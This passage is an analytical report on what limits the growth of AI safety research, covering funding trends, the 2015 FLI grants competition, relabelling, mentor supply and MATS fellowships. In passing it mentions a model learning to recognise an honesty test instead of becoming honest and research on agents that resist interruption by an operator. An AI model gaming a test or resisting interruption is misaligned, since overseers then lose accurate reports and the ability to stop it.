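Companies have paid for interpretability research. Chris Olah and colleagues published an early series of papers on the internal circuits of image-recognition networks in 2020, and Anthropic published the first major work of this kind on language models a year later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then produced much of the best-known research. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of interpretability tools for its open models, which saved outside researchers the cost of making their own. Investors have since put $50 million into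 Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

Grant totals exclude what companies spent on their own safety teams, which was a large amount by the field's standards. Multiplying the estimated size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by twice a typical salary gives about $32 million for 2023, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The grant figure is also too low because general support for a lab or a fellowship often pays for interpretability work without being labelled as interpretability funding.

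Interpretability is therefore poor evidence that a research area can grow without money, but it does show that the money did not have to come from philanthropists. A company also relieves shortages of experienced supervisors, computing power and respectable jobs, so salaries alone do not explain the growth of interpretability.

### Money in 2025 and 2026

Until 2023, philanthropy supplied nearly all the field's grants. Governments have since begun funding it too. Britain has provided about $159 million through its AI safety institute and related programmes, and another $74 million through ARIA, its agency for ambitious research. Canada has committed $36.5 million and Australia almost $20 million. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. Some of this government money pays for staff inside public institutes, so independent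 researchers can't apply for all of it.

Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest philanthropic funder. It finds most of its grants through its own research, but it also publishes calls for proposals. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. A call can change what the field works on as well as how much work it does. For example, most of the evaluation grants that dominated the 2024 count came from a single call for benchmarks.

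Coefficient Giving made much larger grants in 2026. It says it committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. It approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four.

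These grants are the strongest recent evidence that money limits the field. Established organisations planned much larger budgets when a funder encouraged them to, which suggests that their earlier budgets reflected what they expected to get. But it is harder to expand a research team than to plan a larger one. The funder also encouraged grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries, so part of the increase will not pay for additional researchers, and it is too early to know what the rest will buy.

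Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people available to work on them. It also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, in favour of its highest priorities. Some good applicants will therefore go unfunded even though their largest potential donor has money. Lack of money still limits these applicants, even if it doesn't limit the field as a whole.

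EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, similarly concluded that organisations able to hire people and run projects are scarce. The field has many courses and fellowships for individuals, but much less to help anyone start an organisation. In 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing, after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and that a Transformative AI Fund would replace it. Yet the new fund began with only about $1 million and asked donors for more, saying it could use several times that amount.

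Both funders had something to gain from their diagnosis, since Coefficient Giving was recruiting staff and EA Funds was raising money. Both accounts could still be true, because a field can have plenty of money for large, proven groups but too little for people who have not yet started a group. A founder may need only $25,000 for a pilot, a sum too small for most large funders to bother with.

The wealth of AI company staff could make this mismatch much worse. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the company then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $38 billion at that valuation. The actual amount will depend on the price of the company's shares when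 they are sold.

EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended American giving. That total is for all causes, but Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be twice what the listed AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Ransohoff argues that at this scale the shortage is no longer of money but of good places to give it, and that the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide whether enough organisations exist in time. If so, a small grant to a founder now could matter more than a large one after the money arrives. A donor in 2005 could have made the same argument, when the field was much smaller and no such increase in giving was expected.

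## The 2015 grants competition: what seven million dollars drew out

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the first peer-reviewed grants competition for AI safety research. Anyone at a university or non-profit could apply, even if they had never worked on the subject. The competition was the closest thing the field had in its early years to a test of what new money could buy.

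Elon Musk funded the competition by giving the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million. FLI put $6 million into this first round and kept $4 million for areas that later looked promising. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI wanted to support work too speculative or long-term for public funders such as the US National Science Foundation. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

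The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave scientists less than six weeks, from 22 January to 1 March, to submit a short first proposal (*Grants Timeline*, 2015). FLI's president, Tegmark, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 applications requested a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. After a second round of expert review, FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. About 12% of the applications had succeeded, and the winners shared about 7% of the total requested.

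In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy explained that it followed the process closely and added $1,186,000, partly because FLI had to pay out Musk's gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would use up the first year's money and leave later years' money without projects to fund. Open Philanthropy's contribution made short projects possible, and its staff helped several applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

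The round provided about $2.4 million a year, slightly more than the combined budgets of MIRI and FHI shortly before. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 grants. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a new research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The median grant was $125,000, usually for two or three years' work, and 13 were for $100,000 or less.

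### Many applicants, fewer strong proposals

Applicants asked for about 14 times as much money as FLI had available, even though the notice was short and the topic unusual. At first glance, hundreds of researchers wanted to do this work and lacked only the money.

Later competitions had similar odds, however. The Future of Life Institute ran a second round in 2018, again with Musk's money, and reported the results in its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a much larger programme, the Alignment Project, and described its first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

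| Competition | Applications | Projects funded | Share of applications | Share of requested money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | about 300 | 37 | 12% | 7% |
| FLI, 2018 | 181 | 10 | 6% | 4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 8% | not published |

A low success rate does not by itself show that money was the limit, because the rate was lower in 2025 than in 2015, although the field had become many times richer. A first proposal to FLI needed only a few hundred words, a rough budget and a CV, so many people could apply even if they had little to offer. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how many good researchers lacked funding.

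Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers read the first-round applications and concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject several promising ones. They also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect. FLI was raising money from Open Philanthropy at the time, so it had a reason to present the applications favourably. Open Philanthropy eventually decided that $1,186,000 would let FLI fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

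Another dollar was valuable when the budget was $6 million, but at $7.2 million a funder that could have given more saw less reason to. This is close to a direct measurement of what an extra dollar was worth. If strong proposals really ran out that quickly, a much larger gift in 2015 would have gone mainly to weaker ones.

Reviewers disagreed about which proposals were strong. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that all ten would have been rejected in the first round without his support, before FLI had seen full proposals.

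The terms of the competition also put off some good applicants. FLI had emailed finalists to say it expected $250,000 projects to be much more likely to win funding than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to be likelier still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", it urged. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly to blame, though it never had the chance to ask those who withdrew.

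It was also hard to hire anyone with these grants. They averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI paid the multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan appointments and get their universities to approve them. One of the smaller grants gave $49,310 to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. That was enough to pay a part-time researcher for about a year, with a little left for workshops and the website, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015).

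The competition therefore showed a shortage of strong proposals that scientists could put together in a few weeks for roughly $100,000 to $250,000. A professor who would have built a research group for $2 million had little reason to apply, since FLI had reserved grants of that size for policy centres.

### How the projects turned out

In April 2017, about a year and a half after the projects started, Open Philanthropy published an assessment. Much of Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) rests on the judgement of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy to lead its work on AI. Dewey had not examined the projects in depth and expressed low confidence in the ratings. The assessment sorted most of the grants into groups:

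- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six concerned policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded these, and thought that some might have gone ahead anyway.
- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work with or without a grant.
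- Two went to a rationality training centre and its summer programme for gifted students, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

The first two groups make up 13 of the 37 projects. If those 13 account for all the good the competition did, each cost about $550,000. That is several times the median grant but low by the field's later standards, and a donor who had understood this in 2010 might have accepted wasting half the money. On this count, the new money also produced a modest number of new projects, even though 300 applicants asked for it.

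About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If strong proposals had run out at $6 million, more of the eight should have disappointed. The evidence is thin, since the researchers were reporting on their own work and Open Philanthropy did not publish comparable results for the higher-ranked projects. FLI might also have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. Still, the results suggest that the panel could have funded somewhat more proposals without wasting the money.

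The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also told Open Philanthropy that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures overstate the programme's output. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 publications, but some are working papers and technical reports rather than reviewed articles. Its list of events includes a 22-day series of talks and workshops at MIRI, with more than 50 participants from 25 institutions, but also a panel at Davos and two workshops on blockchain. Open Philanthropy used the totals only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety, and thought its own contribution had added little to the totals.

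### Relabelling

The competition left the evaluators more worried about relabelling, in which researchers seeking a grant use the funder's terms to describe work they would have done anyway. If relabelling is common, a field can gain grants, papers and listed researchers while the amount of safety research barely changes. Anyone counting grantees would then conclude that money had made the field grow.

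Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for chosen topics, and found that it took a lot of funding to get them to change subject even slightly. According to an earlier version of the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association, summarising the research, noted that scientists were much more likely to pursue a funding call close to their existing work.

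FLI's average grant was about 6% of that $1 million. Computer science research costs less than biomedical research, so that figure doesn't apply directly. But for a professor with a research group and several other grants, $60,000 a year is a reason to add a related project or find an existing one that fits the call, and very few would drop a research programme for it.

FLI's list of publications looks mixed. One paper introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works alongside a person and has to learn what that person wants. Another was about agents that do not learn to resist interruption by a human operator. Both are plainly safety research. The list also includes papers on hash functions for statistical inference and on privacy in algorithms that learn by trial and error, as well as a technical report from 2013, before the competition began.

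Titles are a poor guide to which grantees had relabelled their work, though. The paper on hash functions came from Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford, whose project aimed to make automated reasoning under uncertainty more reliable, and better inference methods could help with that. Russell's group at Berkeley listed a general paper on planning algorithms as well as the one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell's proposal had promised the latter idea, so in that case the grant funded the work he had described.

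The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) includes a question from a hypothetical applicant about repackaging a mainstream research programme to fit the call. FLI replied that it would not fund such "fishing for money", and would not renew any such grant it had made by mistake. It also narrowed the second round to systems that could match or outperform people at all mental tasks, which made ordinary work harder to pass off as relevant. That may be one reason applications fell from about 300 to 181, although by then researchers also had other funders to approach.

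Relabelling can still do some good. A researcher who has to explain in a proposal how existing work bears on AI safety must at least read about the subject, and may become interested in it. The grantees' later work would show whether this happened in 2015.

### Who stayed in the field

Some of the 37 are easy to trace. Russell later opened the Berkeley centre. AI Watch, a database of positions in the field, lists Paul Christiano, whose grant was for $50,000, at nine organisations, including OpenAI. Owain Evans at Oxford, who was studying how machines could infer human values, won another $225,000 from FLI in 2018. But all three had been thinking about the risks of AI before the competition and would probably have continued without it.

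Ermon is a better example of a mainstream computer scientist who came back. Ermon received $250,000 in 2015 and $100,000 in 2018, the second time for a project on value alignment, which is much closer to the core of AI safety. The first grant may have drawn Ermon further into the field. The change of subject may also reflect the second call, which was narrower, so any applicant would have had to propose something closer to the core to have a chance. Ermon and Evans were the only first-round project leaders among the ten winners in 2018, but FLI did not say how many of the other first-round leaders had applied.

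Even when grants change what scientists study, the effect may not last. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers reported that winners of targeted grants published more than losers and moved closer to the funder's topic, but that both differences faded after four to five years. Myers had data on unsuccessful applicants, but outsiders can't make the same comparison for FLI because the rejected proposals are confidential. If many of the 260 or so rejected applicants went on to do safety research anyway, the grants mattered less than they seem to have, but if almost none did, money may have been a serious obstacle for them.

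Even that comparison would not separate money from legitimacy. Musk donated just after leading AI researchers had signed FLI's open letter calling for this kind of research, and he gave the letter as his reason. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Scientists deciding whether to apply had seen the same signatures. The winners included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. A donor offering the same $6 million in 2010 would have had no such letter to point to, and most of the applications might have come from people who already worked on AI risk.

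## Senior researchers and the capacity to train newcomers

The 2015 competition mostly paid people who could already lead a research project, which newcomers usually can't. People who blame the field's slow growth on a lack of mentors believe newcomers learn to lead projects mainly by working under a senior researcher, someone who can set a research direction and supervise others without needing supervision.

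### What a mentor supplies

A mentor helps a newcomer choose a problem. In an established science, students can find open questions in textbooks and review articles. AI safety researchers still disagree about which questions matter, so someone working alone can easily spend a year on a problem that has little to do with the safety of advanced systems. After interviewing employers in late 2025, MATS described "research taste" as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It is the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

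A mentor also judges results. Suppose a newcomer trains a model to be honest and its score on an honesty test goes up. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. A mentor who has seen a model learn to recognise a test will ask for another check before the newcomer spends six months building on the result.

Employers also rely on mentors to vouch for newcomers' work, which a donor who pays their salaries can't do. MATS found that employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

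Supervision gets worse as a mentor takes on more juniors, mainly because the mentor's time is limited. Ten hours a week gives four juniors two and a half hours each, enough to go through their results and argue about what to do next. Ten juniors would get an hour each, and the mentor might spend much of it remembering where each project stood. The mentor's references would also be less useful because they would be based on less contact. Mentors who add hours to avoid this have less time for their own research, which is how they learn which problems are worth handing out. *How to turn money into AI safety?* acknowledged that internships reduce the research output of the people who run them. Its writer had enough spare research questions to supervise "maybe one person".

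### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Mentors train the people who later become mentors, so their number grows like a population:

yearly growth in mentors = (juniors per mentor × share who become mentors ÷ years of training) − departures

If each mentor trains four juniors over four years and a quarter of them become mentors, each mentor produces one new mentor every four years, or 0.25 a year. If 4% of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors grows by 25% − 4% = 21% a year.

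These inputs are illustrative. They give 21% because that was the target in choosing them, to match the growth rate fitted to the field's technical headcount. The match is therefore no evidence that mentors set the pace. The equation is more useful for comparing what happens when one input changes:

| Change to the inputs | Growth per year | Years for mentors to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3.6 |
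| 2 juniors per mentor | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 6 juniors per mentor | 33.5% | 2.4 |
| One in ten becomes a mentor | 6% | 11.9 |
| One in three becomes a mentor | 29% | 2.7 |
| Training takes 6 years | 13% | 5.8 |
| Training takes 3 years | 29% | 2.7 |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 15% | 5.0 |
| No mentors leave | 25% | 3.1 |

The inputs also affect one another. Giving each mentor eight juniors would raise growth to 46% if a quarter of those juniors still became mentors. But if supervision suffered so much that only one in eight did, growth would fall back to 21%, because twice as many juniors would produce the same number of new mentors as before.

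The equation slightly overstates growth because it is based on a quarter of all juniors finishing their four years of training each year. In a growing field, each intake is larger than the last, so final-year juniors make up less than a quarter of the total. Correcting for this lowers the estimated growth rate from 21% to about 16%.

Technical headcount actually grew faster after 2015, by about 35% a year. If training took four years, each mentor would have needed about ten juniors at a time to keep up with that growth. Two-year training would also have been enough, as would a steady supply of senior people from other fields, whom the equation leaves out. A field that grew this fast probably didn't rely entirely on slowly training its own mentors.

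Early on, though, even fast percentage growth adds very few people. At 21% a year, a field with five mentors gains one more in the first year, while a field with a hundred gains 21. *How to turn money into AI safety?* described the same process for organisations, in which researchers join a growing group, do good work, earn a reputation and leave to start another.

### Fellowships

Fellowships try to get more training from existing mentors. MATS gives each fellow a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, along with a stipend, housing and computing. Kidd, who helps lead the programme, reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and the discussion below it that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025.

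According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out about 200 who clearly fell short, and scoring by a language model removed another 1,187. The mentors saw the remaining 804 and invited 519 to a work test or interview. They ranked 189 and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

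The mentors had therefore found 50% more suitable people than they had places for. The true number of suitable people was probably higher, since a mentor with one place has little reason to rank twenty people. It is less clear what limited the number of places. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, little more than one fellow each. Many mentors have full-time jobs and other people to supervise, so taking on a fellow adds to their work.

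MATS has no shortage of people willing to mentor. According to Kidd, mentor applications are growing by 50% a year, and the number of researchers in the field by 25%. MATS accepted all mentor applicants in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 round. It may have rejected the rest because they weren't good enough, or because it lacked the money and staff to offer more places. Kidd concludes that training programmes and founders are the main limits on growth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that senior researchers are.

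Other programmes have also grown quickly. Pivotal, a research fellowship that usually accepts about 3% of applicants, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. One participant in a discussion of whether applying is worthwhile guessed that acceptance rates across such programmes had stayed roughly constant for two years because places had kept up with interest.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, has expanded by asking less of its mentors. It looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow, and asks them for as little as two hours a week. SPAR offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the previous round, and more than 130 the following spring. Few of its mentors would count as senior researchers by the strict definition, but the programme gives them practice at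 supervising. Its growth shows that basic mentoring can expand within months. The training may be worth less, however, and one of the leaders of MATS said he would bet that SPAR participants' research has much less impact on average.

MATS reported in 2026 that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and its website now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. These figures are limited evidence of good training, because MATS chooses people who were likely to succeed anyway. Its staff wrote in 2024 that ten weeks is too short to train even a fast learner from scratch, so they look for applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". A better test would compare fellows' careers with those of applicants who just missed a place.

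The share of fellows who become mentors is harder to find. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, and using that figure in the equation gives growth of only 6% a year. This is probably too low, because people can supervise others without founding an organisation and many alumni finished only recently.

The number of mentors may also grow without giving the field more of the judgement it needs. In the discussion of Kidd's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, said that the typical MATS fellow had got worse with each recent round, and that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that figure and replied that fellows' technical ability, test scores and ratings from mentors had all risen. Habryka thought the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only skill in machine learning. Another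 commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. If the critics are right, fellowships have increased the number of people who can run experiments much faster than the number who know which experiments matter.

### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice asked employers what they lack. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. They found the common claim that a shortage of research leaders was the main limit on the field "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, which often needed someone good at managing people more than another original thinker.

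Groups with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money instead. Most had formed around one founder's ideas and wanted people to carry them out. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, said there were plenty around whose ideas weren't very good. In a comment on the study, yams recalled several employers saying they wanted about 50 people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and only one or two to come up with new directions. Each research programme could probably have absorbed more than a hundred people if it had had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money.

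One reader pointed out the weakness of asking existing organisations what they need, comparing it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation whose founder sets the direction doesn't need a second founder, but the field may need more people who could lead new organisations. The study is therefore better evidence of how existing groups could grow than of how many groups the field could support.

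In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and this time concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding organisations back. Even organisations with money had nobody to train junior staff, so they hired only people who needed very little supervision. This kept out promising newcomers, some of whom could have become mentors themselves. Employers also found three-month fellowships too short to show whether someone could do well without close supervision.

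The change from 2024 to 2025 would fit a situation in which money had become more plentiful and the supply of mentors had not kept up. But the later study is an impressionistic synthesis of interviews rather than a measurement, and its interviewees were different. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it raises money to train the kind of people it found to be in short supply. Some of the evidence also suggests a limit other than mentorship, since a few large organisations had room to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits.

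### The summit of February 2026

The summit attendees' view that talent, not funding, limits AI safety has been influential partly because the organisers published it alongside survey answers from 59 attendees. The survey covered how likely a catastrophe was, when AI would be able to do most jobs and which areas deserved more resources, but not whether people or money were scarcer. The organisers drew the conclusion about talent from the attendees' memos, so no survey figure supports it.

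"Talent" doesn't necessarily mean research mentors either. The attendees may have been thinking mainly of founders, managers and people who understand government. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas to receive significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15%. One respondent wanted less emphasis on junior programmes and more on experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

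The critic who thought the organisers had invited like-minded people also objected that the organisers had given attendees memos by prominent members of the same circle, then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that this circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another critic listed groups outside it, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people around MIRI. One attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented.

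The organisers accepted that they had selected for concern about existential risk. They added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. This is a reasonable defence of the survey but a weaker one of the statement about talent, which came from the memos themselves. The MATS interviews are better evidence, although they draw on an overlapping network and so aren't fully independent.

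### Can donors buy mentors?

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Marius Hobbhahn disputed the idea that the supply of mentors was fixed. He argued that all senior people had once been junior, and that many fairly junior people in AI safety would already make good mentors because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts. He added that many of the best mentors worked full-time at AI companies and had little reason to teach outsiders, and that new organisations would give more people the chance to lead research and learn from their mistakes.

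He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counted those who could contribute within about six months "if provided with decent mentorship". Most of the difference therefore consists of people who need mentorship, which is supposed to be scarce. But even by the lower figure, there were no places for half of those ready to work.

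Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person to try out a research idea for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. If a group failed, its members would have gained experience and could look for jobs elsewhere, so little would be lost.

Apollo is a good example of what he had in mind. It had 19 staff in the 2025 headcount, and Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, now mentors others there. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He went from fellow to head of an organisation within about two years, half the training time in the worked example. MATS also took on the researcher Neel Nanda as a mentor when he had few papers and little mentoring experience. The person who recruited him now considers him one of the most impactful mentors in the field. Both cases suggest that some people can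 start mentoring much earlier than employers assume, though nobody has collected the cases in which people started early and did badly.

Nanda is more cautious about new organisations. He finds it hard to think of a successful one without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Founders constantly have to make difficult judgements, with nobody to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. The grantmaker in charge of technical safety at Open Philanthropy replied to Hobbhahn that funding new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often led to complications that grants for academic research did not, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them. Redwood Research had tried to grow fairly quickly and then decided to shrink.

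Another commenter suggested that people able to found an organisation could do more good as managers in existing ones. This depends on how fast those organisations are hiring and whether they would support the person's ideas. Someone with an unusual research plan might have to abandon it to get a job.

Money can buy management more easily than any other part of mentorship. Each MATS fellow has a research manager, who helps with planning and careers while the mentor concentrates on the science. In the comments on the 2024 study, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, compared with the four juniors per mentor in the example. Management skills are also common outside AI safety, but they do not transfer perfectly. Anthropic's interpretability team said in 2024 that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. It had struggled to find people who had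 experience of research or engineering, could manage others and were enthusiastic about its research.

Donors can also pay experienced scientists to change fields. According to yams and colleagues, good experimental researchers from outside may need six months or more to learn the subject, which is still much quicker than training someone from the start. People who can develop original research directions are almost impossible to hire from outside, because they learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in long conversations with others in the field. Coefficient Giving's $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is partly a bet that outstanding scientists can learn to reason this way too. Higher pay is less useful if it only moves existing mentors from one safety organisation to another.

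The field may also be wasting experienced people who already want to join. In 2026 interviews, professionals in technology, policy, law and other areas, averaging about 15 years' experience, described very slow hiring. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Few of these candidates were research scientists, so hiring them faster would not directly produce more research mentors, but it could free existing mentors from administration.

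### A shortage of money with a delay

Money can change every input in the growth equation. It can pay for research managers, who let each mentor take more juniors, and for longer fellowships, which let more juniors become mentors. It can also attract experienced recruits, who need less training, and raise pay, which keeps mentors from leaving. In that sense, a shortage of mentors partly reflects too little earlier spending.

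The delay is long, however. Suppose a field has 50 mentors and a donor raises the share of juniors who become mentors from a quarter to a third. The number of mentors then grows by 29% a year instead of 21%. After one year the field has about 65 mentors instead of 61, and after ten years it has about 655 instead of 336.

This only works if the donor knows how to raise the share. Paying for more juniors does not raise it, and longer training may not either if nobody has good problems to give them. In recent rounds, MATS offered an extension to roughly 80% of fellows who applied for one. Most of those who want more time therefore already get it, but what they learn depends on the mentor.

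### Companies as employers of mentors

AI companies can outbid most of the organisations that train newcomers. Anthropic runs a fellowship that began as a pilot with 10 to 15 places and matches people with its researchers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes pay equivalent to about $200,000 a year. MATS will pay $1,600 a week for its 12-week summer 2027 programme, plus free housing and food. That comes to $19,200, up from its previous summer stipend of $15,000. MATS has also doubled its computing budget to $24,000 per fellow. The extra money makes each place more attractive but doesn't increase the number of places.

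Anthropic says that more than 35% of its past fellows went on to work on safety full time at the company, and that it has helped many more to do so elsewhere. Safety work at a company still counts towards the field's growth, but the supply of mentors depends on whether those people go on to train others. If they don't, they count as departures in the growth equation. Raising departures from 4% to 10% a year would leave the field with 40% fewer mentors after ten years.

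Many senior researchers continue to mentor after joining AI companies. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies give back some of the teaching capacity they take. Junior researchers can also learn things from the companies' experiments that they could not learn elsewhere. But a company mentor will tend to choose problems that are useful to the company, and can stop taking fellows when work gets busy. When a senior researcher leaves a university or non-profit, a whole group may lose its supervisor, even if that person later mentors one fellow each summer.

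### AI that does research

AI could reduce the need for mentors by doing much of the work that juniors now do. Teams at some leading companies told MATS in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents building entire software features alone. The employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. A senior researcher directing ten agents could test more ideas than one supervising four people, so a shortage of mentors would limit research less.

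The same interviews suggested that AI makes experienced people more valuable. Senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed a program badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. Eighteen months earlier, yams and colleagues had found very little demand for such people.

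If AI agents replace juniors, research may speed up but train fewer future mentors. With two juniors per mentor instead of four, the number of mentors would grow by 8.5% a year rather than 21%. But a newcomer with capable agents can run many more experiments and may learn to judge results sooner. If this cut training from four years to two, the number of mentors would grow by 46% a year with four juniors per mentor.

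AI systems have also advanced a great deal since those interviews. MATS already uses them for much of its selection, which spares mentors from reading more than a thousand applications. If they also become good at choosing safety problems and judging results, the field will need far fewer human mentors, though it will still need some people who can tell whether the systems' judgement can be trusted.

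## Legitimacy: whether respected scientists would take part

Legitimacy is a subject's standing as respectable work among mainstream scientists, universities and public funders. Without it, a young scientist may turn down a well-paid, well-supervised place in a new field because taking it would look bad to future employers. A field can become famous without gaining legitimacy. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that inaccurate press coverage of AI risk would make AI researchers hostile to even discussing it. Money doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", even though donors had been paying for it for years.

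A scientist can also respect a subject without agreeing with its main arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### A student's decision

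A doctoral student in machine learning in 2012 who hoped to become a professor needed papers at the main conferences, which count for more than journals in this field. The adviser, whose grants probably paid the student, also had to accept the topic.

Suppose a student has a 20% chance of a professorship after a conventional thesis but only 10% after one on AI safety, and values the job at $1 million more than the next best career. Choosing AI safety then costs the student $100,000 on average. A donor's stipend covers none of this, because the student would get a stipend for the conventional thesis too. If respected scientists endorse the subject and the chance rises to 18%, the cost falls to $20,000, which saves 50 such students a total of $4 million. A donor could offer each student the $100,000 instead, but that would not persuade an adviser who refuses to supervise the thesis.

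In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) described the wider problem as one of "chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors to host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet and present results. Professors have little reason to take up a subject that no student wants to study and no conference will publish, and students have little reason to choose one that no professor will supervise. Funding only one of the three may therefore achieve very little. Open Philanthropy tried to fund them all, with grants to professors, a planned fellowship for PhD students and support for workshops.

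### Why computer scientists had stayed away

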